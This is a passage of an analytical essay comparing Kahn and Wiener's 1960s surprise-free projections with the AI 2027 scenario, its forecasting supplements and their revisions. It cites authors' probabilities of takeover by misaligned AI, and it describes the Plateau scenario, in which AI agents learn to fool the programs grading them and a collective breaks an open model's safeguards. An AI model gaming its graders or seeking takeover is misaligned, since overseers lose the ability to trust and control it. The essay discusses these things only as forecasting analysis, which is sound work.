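The Centre's nine questions mix decisions that governments can make, such as whether twenty of them sign an agreement, with facts they can't choose, such as whether alignment turns out to be easy.

The two endings of *AI 2027* differ in more than the committee's decision. In the slowdown ending, the committee chooses to slow down, and the researchers also succeed in building a superintelligence that obeys. If they had slowed down and failed, the ending might have been as bad as the race ending. Anyone who compares only the two stories will give the committee credit for the researchers' success as well as for its own decision.

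According to Hamamoto, Lifland later put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. Plan C leads to the slowdown ending and Plan D to the race ending. Lifland said he was not confident in the exact figures, which assume a start in 2029 rather than 2027. If they are roughly right, slowing down improves the odds by about 15 percentage points, whereas in the stories it determines whether humanity survives.

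Iklé also saw that guiding predictions are hard to check afterwards, because nobody can reconstruct where the rejected option would have led. If a real company faced the committee's choice and slowed down, the race ending would remain untested. Events can show whether *AI 2027* was accurate up to the point where its endings split, and whether at most one of those endings was accurate.

### Why few sets carry probabilities

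Kahn and Wiener left out probabilities because they saw no differences worth recording. Over thirty-three years, they wrote, the curve of probabilities often looks very flat, so that "no particular course of events seems more likely than another". They compared themselves to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay, and said they had to make almost arbitrary choices to get started. Iklé used the same example to warn that people who can't choose between equal options tend to invent a difference and then believe in it. Calling one of several equally likely worlds "standard" carries some of that risk.

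The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, not about which was most probable. The worry is reasonable, since Shell's managers had treated the middle of three scenarios as a best guess.

But there is also a technical obstacle to assigning probabilities, which add up to 100% only if the futures don't overlap and leave nothing out. The canonical variations don't meet this condition, since Kahn and Wiener expected the real world to move between them. The Centre's 512 combinations do, but its five scenarios leave out futures that it considered perfectly possible.

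Lifland had to revise the plans considerably in his supplement to meet the test. He split Plan C in two, with a slowdown of at least one month for C and at least two for C+. He defined Plan D as devoting at least 1% of resources to safety, and called anything lower "Plan E". He grouped Plan S with everything else in a remainder category. The answers still depend on the wording. A summary of the interview with Kokotajlo gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", somewhat higher than the 3–15% in the supplement.

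I think the effort was worth it. All five authors who gave figures consider Plan D the most likely, which readers could not guess from a document that is mostly about Plan A. The estimates also show a disagreement that is not visible in the stories. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at about 20%, Lifland and Dean at about half, and Larsen and Kokotajlo at roughly 70%. Plan C leads to the slowdown ending, in which no such takeover happens, yet Larsen and Kokotajlo, who helped write that ending, now think a takeover is more likely than not on that path.

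## Steady trends or sudden change as the baseline

Kahn and Wiener's eight variations and the two endings of *AI 2027* all depart from a baseline, the future their authors treat as the normal course of events. Kahn and Wiener based theirs on trends that had run for centuries. The AI Futures Project expected the trends of the early 2020s to hold for less than two years and then accelerate sharply. A baseline also determines which events count as interruptions, and both groups left most interruptions out.

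### The multifold trend

Kahn and Wiener treated their thirteen long-term trends as elements of a single "multifold trend" in Western society. Some are measurable, such as population, urbanisation and literacy, and others are cultural. The first on the list is a move towards "Sensate" culture, the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's term for a worldly and practical outlook, as opposed to a religious or heroic one. Two more concern change itself, as societies had created permanent institutions for research and innovation, and the tempo of change was rising.

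In a late-1960s lecture at Tufts University, recorded as *Herman Kahn*, Kahn said that the multifold trend went back about a thousand years and that he assumed it would run for another thirty. He granted that it had ebbs and flows, and gave Hitler's Germany as an ebb. He said that from his lofty position he didn't distinguish them much, though anyone caught in one would notice. He was joking, but a government can't learn much about the next thirty years from knowing that a trend will continue if Nazi Germany counts as a fluctuation in it.

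Kahn and Wiener used their own judgement to turn trends into a projection. In Daedalus they contrasted their surprise-free projection with the economist's "naive projection", which just continues current tendencies. A naive projection put world population in 2000 at about 7.2 billion. Theirs was 6.4 billion, because they took account of the evidence and theory that already shaped people's expectations. "Surprise-free" therefore means free of surprises for the people making the projection. Two groups with different theories can start from the same data and arrive at different surprise-free futures.

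Members of the Commission on the Year 2000 knew how easily readers forget the assumptions behind a projection. Roger Revelle recalled an official projection from 1935 that the United States would have 165 million people in 1990. The population had already reached about 190 million by 1965. The projection assumed that the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, but everybody had accepted the number and ignored that assumption.

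Kahn and Wiener also tried their method on the past. They thought a surprise-free projection made in 1900 might have shown a confident, Western-dominated world of parliaments and Christianity, with Britain and France losing ground to Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan. The next thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Soviet Union, the Great Depression and fascism. The thirty-three after that brought another world war, mass murder, decolonisation and the Cold War. Kahn and Wiener doubted that any person or research group could have predicted most of this.

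They made the projection anyway, and their list for the last third of the century "excludes precisely the kinds of dramatic or surprising events that dominated" the first two. By their own reckoning, the method would have failed in both of the periods they tried it on. They also warned that it would be very surprising if the world went thirty-three years without many political and technological surprises. They suggested that a sceptical reader use the projection as a norm for comparison and disagreement. That use is sensible only if the reader also looks at the alternatives.

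### Computers in the standard world

Computers appear throughout the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought likely by 2000. Businesses would use them everywhere to store and retrieve information. Homes and firms would pay for metered time on shared public computers, and a home computer would run the household and communicate with the outside world. Credit and banking would be automatic and immediate. In number 76, the closest to present-day AI, computers would help with translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design, and would serve to some degree "as a general intellectual collaborator". Kahn and Wiener expected that many people would want governments to restrain some of the innovations, including the pooling of personal records in high-speed processors and new surveillance techniques.

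In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener calculated that if computers kept improving by a factor of ten every two or three years, they would be at least a hundred billion times better by the end of the century, and people would have to rethink every idea about what computers could not do. They expected computers to match or surpass some of the most human-like intellectual abilities by 2000. They wrote that if computers proved unable to do so, this would be one of the most important discoveries of the century.

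Some AI researchers of the time were bolder. John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, according to a later account by the roboticist Hans Moravec, cited by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of twenty-five "less likely" possibilities. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, they explained that the phrase meant even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which covers any probability from about 17% to 83%.

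Even the bottom of that range is a one-in-six chance, yet nothing in the standard world depends on whether true AI arrives. The eight canonical variations don't deal with it either, since they vary the relations between countries. The central idea of *AI 2027* was already in print, because the mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. But a surprise-free projection leaves out any event that is less likely than not, however large its effects would be.

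### What the standard world missed

Kahn and Wiener expected rich countries to depend less on cheap or convenient raw materials as their economies moved into services. Their list of a hundred innovations included the commercial extraction of oil from shale. Six years later the Arab oil embargo showed how much those countries still depended on cheap oil from one region.

Kahn and Wiener were also too optimistic about growth. Their best estimate for American output in 2000 was near the top of their range, and reaching the top would have required growth of about 5% a year for thirty-five years. The economy grew by a little over 3% a year. They were optimistic because nearly all governments seemed to be learning how to keep their economies stable and growing, and they wrote that without this they would not take "such a sanguine view of future economic prospects". But in the 1970s inflation and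 unemployment rose together, and governments struggled to control either.

They were wrong about China in a more revealing way, because they had considered rapid growth there and left it out of their projection. Their list of excluded surprises contains "an economically dynamic China, with 10 per cent annual growth rate". China grew at close to that rate for three decades from the late 1970s.

The Hudson Institute had a chance to revise the baseline after the oil shock. In September 1974, in *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) described "a shattering experience of broken expectations" over oil. They expanded the multifold trend from thirteen elements to sixteen, one of which covered environmental limits. They still projected that, barring extreme mismanagement or bad luck, world growth from 1975 to 1985 would be the fastest in history, at perhaps 6% a year, which turned out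 to be about twice the actual rate.

According to a footnote, the Institute put the odds against a deep world depression in the 1970s at 5 to 1 before the 1973 war in the Middle East, 3 to 1 by early 1974, and 2 to 1 by September. The probability of a depression had therefore doubled in a year, from about 17% to 33%. Kahn and Martel moved the depression to a separate scenario, Standard World #2, and kept record growth in the first one. They were honest about the odds, but a manager who read only the main projection would hardly have known that the odds had changed.

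The Soviet Union survives in every version. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener projected that it would enter the postindustrial class by 2000 with 350 million people, and that East Germany would become a new intermediate power. In 1974 Kahn and Martel mentioned a "disintegrating U.S.S.R.", citing the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, but only in a list of other possibilities that also included an alliance between the Soviet Union and Taiwan. They rated German reunification as very unlikely.

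Yet Kahn and Martel understood the Soviet Union's weakness well. In another footnote they noted that about half of its territory could be considered colonised, that Ukraine had its own national identity, and that the state could never hold together under parliamentary rule because it needed a secret police. In the late 1980s the Soviet leadership relaxed repression and allowed contested elections, and by the end of 1991 the republics had become independent. Kahn and Martel had described the mechanism correctly seventeen years in advance, but they didn't let it affect their baseline.

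### Straight lines until 2027

For 2025 and 2026, the AI Futures Project used a method similar to Kahn and Wiener's, extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and standard test scores. In its scenario, by the end of 2026, AI uses 2.5% of American power capacity, OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year, and the stock market has risen 30%.

After that point in *AI 2027*, AI contributes enough to AI research to change the trends themselves, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithmic research is 50% faster than it would be without AI. It is three times as fast by January 2027 and around 50 times as fast by September. Kahn and Wiener's multifold trend also included a rising tempo of change, but they didn't explain what would drive the acceleration or how far it could go.

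AI 2027 interrupts its story at this point with a box headed "Why our uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026". The forecasters revised their trendlines upward to account for the feedback, but they say "these dynamics are inherently much less predictable". Their range runs from five times faster to five times slower than the story, so the year's climb to superhuman AI could take about ten weeks or last until the end of 2031. Five years would give a government time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, but in ten weeks it could do little more than use the plans it already had.

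In *Inference Magazine*, a reviewer of the AI Futures Project's scenario questioned whether it follows steady trends before 2027. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, an agent that can handle four-hour tasks at the start of a year can handle thirteen-hour tasks at the end. One of the project's two methods for forecasting when superhuman programmers will arrive instead has agents go from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months during 2026. The forecasters argued that an agent trained on one-hour tasks can chain several together without much extra training. The reviewer doubted that such training carries over so easily. Some of the forecast acceleration therefore comes from an assumption about how AI learns, before AI has done much to speed up AI research.

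The same reviewer also thought that superhuman programmers would speed up research much less than they do in the scenario, where OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of such a programmer in March 2027 and its research goes five times faster. The reviewer expected a speedup between 20% and three times, because AI companies are short of computing power for experiments. Ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one, and one source said that companies test a new design at ten or twelve sizes before using it. If programming took almost no time, researchers would have more experiments waiting for the same chips.

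The forecasters had anticipated some of this. They argued that fast, cheap AI programmers could catch bugs before they waste an expensive run, restart experiments that break overnight, and test several changes at once. The reviewer replied that if those savings were so large, companies would already have hired people to make them. That reply isn't decisive, because a company might assign an AI to watch every run even if it may not be worthwhile to pay an engineer to do it. The size of the speedup matters a great deal, though. A steady trend remains a decent approximation if research goes 20% faster and a year's work takes ten months, but not if research goes five times faster and the same work takes ten weeks.

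### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative to this baseline is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will spread through the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

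Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps that can move at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use the products. The last step is usually the slowest. When factories first got electric motors, many owners just replaced the central steam engine and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the buildings, machines and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to adapt slowly to AI too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. On this view, a burst of progress in the laboratory could leave most of the economy little changed for years.

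The Daedalus volume contains an early case in favour of this view. In 1961 the United States had more men out of work than at any time since the Depression, and many people feared that automation would eliminate jobs on a large scale. Daniel Patrick Moynihan told the Commission that the government's labour statisticians had seen no sign of this in their productivity figures. He said they turned out to know more about it than the alarmists did. But productivity figures only reflect a technology once people are using it, so they would not have given early warning of a change that was still in the laboratory.

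In *AI 2027*, the decisive change happens inside OpenBrain, which invents the new systems and is also their most important user, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. Slow adoption elsewhere would cut OpenBrain's revenue, leaving less money for chips, but would not otherwise stop its AI systems from speeding up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the later part of the story, in which AI has to build factories and run governments. They also doubt that great ability in a laboratory translates directly into power outside it.

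Later exchanges narrowed the disagreement. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a system that could match people in all areas, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They still disagreed, mainly about how soon that could happen. The two baselines therefore predict much the same kind of world for the years before such a system exists.

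The Centre for Future Generations wrote a different kind of slow scenario, Plateau, in which AI itself stops improving much. Developers run out of good data, and artificial data proves expensive and ineffective. AI agents learn to fool the programs that grade their work, so skills learned in one field don't carry over to others. Businesses take years to fit AI into complicated processes. A trade war and a recession scare off investors, and by late 2026 progress has levelled off. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on one last training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has had.

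If the run disappoints, AI shares crash and start-ups fold, but ordinary users keep their cheap assistants, and by 2029 most people see AI as one more tool. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model with open weights four months later. By December 2027 a research collective has broken its safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of automated attacks. The second ending shows that the baseline is fragile, since one successful run is enough to end the plateau.

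Progress did not level off in 2026, so the dates in the Plateau scenario are already wrong. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose view never required AI to stop improving. But anyone who expected a technical ceiling to keep AI a normal technology now has to rely on slow adoption.

The Centre wrote that disruption was already built into existing AI and that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". This is hard to reconcile with the milder ending of Plateau, in which doctors learn to check an AI's advice, large firms defend themselves against increased cybercrime, and the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. Investors would certainly find that disruptive, but for most other people it looks much like the spread of the internet, which is the kind of change that Narayanan and Kapoor call normal.

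Kahn's baseline also included large social change. In the *Herman Kahn* lecture, he compared the coming postindustrial culture to the beginning of farming and to the industrial revolution, and reported a growing belief that the new change would be at least as big. Steady trends can transform a society if they are steep enough and last long enough, but a baseline built on them leaves out a break in the trends.

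### A sudden change with few surprises

An *AI 2027* co-author called the scenario "a conservative position where the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing". That description fits Kahn and Wiener's definition of a surprise-free projection quite well, though the *Inference* reviewer who quoted it found it hard to reconcile with a story in which AI may kill nearly everyone by the end of the decade. A surprise-free projection includes whatever theory affects its authors' expectations, and the *AI 2027* team expects AI to speed up AI research, so they would be surprised if it didn't. *AI 2027* can therefore be a surprise-free projection even though it describes sudden change, and so it may share the weaknesses of earlier surprise-free projections.

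The resemblance is closest in politics. Governments in *AI 2027* take many actions, including espionage and nationalisation, but nearly all are responses to AI. No recession, war or election upset with another cause changes the shared storyline. Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, but neither happens. The standard world failed mainly on political and economic shocks, and the biggest of these began in oil ministries and party congresses rather than in laboratories.

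Even the political reactions may be too predictable. In the race ending, the American committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China for good. The reviewer objected that great powers don't think about strategic stability this way. If one side seemed about to escape nuclear deterrence, both would be frightened, and each would have reason to let the other inspect its systems. The AI Futures Project took that possibility seriously in *AI 2040*, where inspection is the basis of Plan A.

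The technology is less fixed than the politics. The AI Futures Project counts "paradigm shifts", such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models, as part of ordinary progress in algorithms. Its trendline already assumes that new ideas will keep coming, so the story doesn't need to introduce them as surprises. Kahn and Wiener did something similar when they made the institutionalisation of research one of their thirteen trends. This is a reasonable way to treat many small discoveries, but it works badly for a single large one that changes who is ahead, such as a method that needs far fewer chips and so removes most of the American advantage.

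The actors hardly change either. OpenBrain leads, its American rivals follow three to nine months behind, and a single Chinese collective chases them with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Kahn and Wiener, looking thirty-three years ahead, expected their hierarchy of two superpowers and five large powers to last another decade or two. A fixed ranking is a much safer assumption over two or three years, but AI companies can rise and fall faster than states, and the outcome of the story depends on who is a few months ahead.

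So the charge is largely right about politics and actors, and only partly right about technology. The short time span does help to answer it, since fewer outside shocks are likely in three years than in thirty-three. That defence weakens if events run five times slower, because the same politicians and companies would then have to stay in place into the 2030s. The forecasters' range for 2027 allows for the same events happening faster or slower, but a depression or a war over Taiwan would lead to different events. Kahn and Martel at least gave their depression a separate scenario, and a recession helps to cause the Centre's plateau.

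## The numerical models beneath the stories

A baseline needs calculated quantities as well as events. Kahn and Wiener projected each country's output over a third of a century at an assumed growth rate. The AI Futures Project ran thousands of computer simulations and published the code. The simulations are far more elaborate than Kahn and Wiener's growth tables, but the results of both depend mostly on a few numbers that the forecasters chose by judgement.

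### Growth rates in The Year 2000

Gross national product (GNP) is the value of what a country's residents produce in a year. Kahn and Wiener projected it to 2000 by compounding a country's 1965 output at a range of assumed growth rates. This takes one line of arithmetic per country, and the result is very sensitive to the rate. Over 33 years, output grows by a factor of 2.65 at 3% a year and 3.65 at 4%, so one extra percentage point makes final output 38% higher. Nobody can know a country's average growth over the next generation to within a percentage point.

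American GNP was about $690 billion in 1965, and Kahn and Wiener's range for 2000 implies growth of roughly 2.2% to 5% a year. Output actually grew a little over 3% a year, reaching somewhat more than $2,200 billion in 1965 dollars. This fell within their range, but the range was wide enough to cover almost any peacetime history.

For China, growth at the excluded rate of 10% a year multiplies output by eight from 1978 to 2000, while growth at 5% multiplies it by less than three.

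The Soviet Union shows a different problem. Extrapolating a country's growth rate assumes that the country will still exist, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by 2000, so there was no Soviet GNP to compare with the projection.

A reader in 1967 could redo all of this with a slide rule but couldn't find out why one country got a higher rate than another.

### Chips

*AI 2027* came with five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals of AI systems. The first three contain most of the numbers behind the plot. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

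*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures the world's AI computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Dean estimated that the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027, growth of about 2.25 times a year. He got this rate by multiplying the yearly growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times, a long-run trend) by the yearly growth in the total area of chips produced (about 1.65 times). Advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the special memory itself limit production. Dean expected capacity in both to double every year, then reduced that rate because each generation is harder to make.

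The leading company's computing power grows about fortyfold, faster than the world total, as its share of that total rises from about 5% to 20%. By the end of 2027, it uses 35% of this power for research experiments and only 6% to run the AI researchers, which is enough for a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed.

Dean wrote that his estimates of how many chips are produced and who gets them are mostly independent of the story, while everything after that assumes that AI improves as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. The figure of a million fast-thinking copies depends on that assumption, so it can't be evidence for the story.

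The independent part has been fairly accurate. Dean's table lists 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives a total of more than 15 million. Epoch AI also estimated that the world's stock tripled during 2025, while Dean had expected it to roughly double.

### Longer tasks

The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), uses two methods to estimate when one milestone, the "superhuman coder", will arrive. It defines this as an AI capable and efficient enough that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer.

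The simpler method extends a trend found by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds with a given probability, which it calls the AI's "time horizon". In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best public models, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take a person that long.

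Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated how long the horizon must get before a model counts as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months of real work would be enough, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones.

The AI 2027 Timelines Forecast assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the faster pace since 2024. It adds about four months for making the AI coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than the ones they sell.

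If a work year is 2,000 hours, 15 minutes must double about ten times to reach Jurkovic's threshold and about sixteen times to reach Lifland's. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 45 months for Jurkovic's threshold and 72 for Lifland's, so the disagreement about the threshold changes the arrival date by more than two years.

### Shorter doublings

But Lifland gave only a 45% probability to steady doublings, and gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic gave superexponential growth a 40% probability.

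It sounds like a modest assumption. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on, and the total time is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of that time. Lifland and Jurkovic used 4.5 months, which puts the limit at 45 months, or December 2028 if the count starts in March 2025.

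On this curve, the threshold chosen for a superhuman coder hardly changes the forecast date. Jurkovic's ten doublings take about 29 months and Lifland's sixteen take about 37, so two thresholds that differ by a factor of 80 are reached less than eight months apart. The gap is small because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected doublings to get easier because someone who can manage a one-month project probably has most of the skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may require new ones. METR's data also showed faster growth since 2024, though from few models. These reasons support some acceleration, but they don't justify choosing 10% per doubling over 3%, for which the limit would be 150 months. The April version of the model nevertheless treated the 10% as certain.

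The simulation then added a second source of acceleration, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. This makes even the "steady" curve bend upwards. The resulting median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for both forecasters, and Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039.

### Gaps

Lifland trusted the other method more. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had scored both people and models. The forecasters estimated when an AI would match the best humans there, and then listed what would still separate it from a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

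| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people much longer | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Two professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied the other column. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months and theirs to about 75, though summing medians gives only a rough total. The two sets of estimates differ most on feedback and unknown obstacles, for which there was very little data.

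This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. After allowing for wars, recessions and mistakes in the models, Lifland's overall median was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the story. 2027 was one of the most likely years in the models, but all three overall medians were later.

### A century of research in a year

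The takeoff supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), starts where the timelines supplement stops, with the arrival of a superhuman coder. It assumes this happens in March 2027 and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence with no further growth in computing power for training. It places two milestones in between. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including deciding which experiments are worth running. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by more than the best exceeds the typical researcher at a leading company.

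They estimated how long each step would take human researchers without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work (the AI R&D progress multiplier).

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, or 0 with 15% probability | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
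| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the coding itself about a hundred times faster, but the first multiplier is 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

Four years of human work takes nearly ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. Since the multiplier rises between milestones, the simulation's median of just under four months is about what one would expect. The later steps work the same way, and 118 years of human research fit into roughly thirteen months.

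The ranges are more informative than the medians. For the last step, the 80% range for how long humans alone would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years, which is so wide that it means nobody knows. The simulation still turns this into a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, four months later than the story's date of December 2027.

The supplements also give different values for the starting multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 5 for a superhuman coder. In the timelines model, Jurkovic used 5.5 and Lifland 8.5, with a range from 2.5 to 40.

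### The dispute over the timelines model

Lifland began correcting the timelines model within weeks, in May 2025, after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. The most important fix concerned diminishing returns. In the original model, a permanent doubling of research effort permanently doubled the rate of improvement. That fix alone moved the median of the time-horizon method by 13 months. With the other changes, that median went from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median of the gaps method went from December 2028 to March 2030.

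In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the supplement. Much of it was about the accelerating curve, which reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. Another reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland answered that anyone who starts from a much lower horizon should also think the accelerating curve less likely. That is sensible, but the original program used the same probability for that curve at every horizon. In the May version, Lifland made the probability rise as the horizon grows.

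titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was between 3% and 30%. The cause turned out to be a bug. In an example that Lifland and Jurkovic later added to the supplement, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. Halfway there it should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. AI was helping too much, too early, and this had brought the median forward by about nine months.

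Other complaints concerned presentation. The supplement shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reaches the human maximum in 2026, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters typed in, and Lifland's range ran to 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the supplement gives those dates. A graph that the team shared widely didn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%.

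Titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's data, and they put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. METR's plain exponential gave a date of 2031 with Jurkovic's threshold and 2035 with Lifland's.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, apologised for the graph, and paid titotal and Johnson bounties of $500 each. In a longer reply, they calculated that the corrections together moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They kept the accelerating curve and wrote that they should have given it more weight, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

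The underlying disagreement was about what such a model is for. titotal thought people should not base decisions on a model unless it has a strong theoretical justification or a record of fitting the data. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that people have to decide anyway. They argued that someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on when AI will transform the job market, even without naming a year, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone.

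The AI 2027 team is right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the bet. But that is a reason to have some model, and METR's simple extrapolation is one. Their model mainly added two kinds of acceleration, which were the parts with the least evidence. In December 2025 the team attached a disclaimer to both supplements saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The AI Futures Model

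That month the project replaced both supplements with a single program, the AI Futures Model, which anyone can run on a website with their own numbers. The model has three stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers.

"Effective compute" drives the model. It is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. To improve the software, a company needs both labour and chips for experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The old timelines model counted only labour.

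With Lifland's parameters, the new median for a superhuman coder was about five years later than in the old time-horizon model. The team broke down the difference for a single run with accelerating doublings and every parameter at its median, where the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller speedup before coding is fully automated. Counting experiment chips added one year, slower growth in computing power and staff added another, and new parameter values made up the rest. The project said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, so most of the five-year shift came from faults in the April model rather than from events since.

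The model of takeoff changed as well. In the 2025 supplement, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would finish in 3.3 times the time the first one took. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. That series never finishes, and takeoff needs more computing power to keep going. But in 38% of simulations the doublings still got shorter. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether this ratio is above or below 1, and the evidence is compatible with either.

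### Three revisions in eight months

The first regular update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), came out in April 2026. It used a new milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

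Part of the reason was data. METR had revised its measurements, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their doubling-time estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration could therefore be a single shift to a faster trend, which would not lead to an infinite horizon. That would require doublings that keep getting shorter.

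Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. This one judgement may therefore account for up to a third of his eighteen-month revision.

By August the team preferred a different measure to time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

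This is about as simple as Kahn's growth tables, and just as sensitive. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers gives these dates:

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experiment | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's experiment | Spring 2029 |
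| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

The experiment's figure is too low. METR (2026) explained that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI presumably helps those developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

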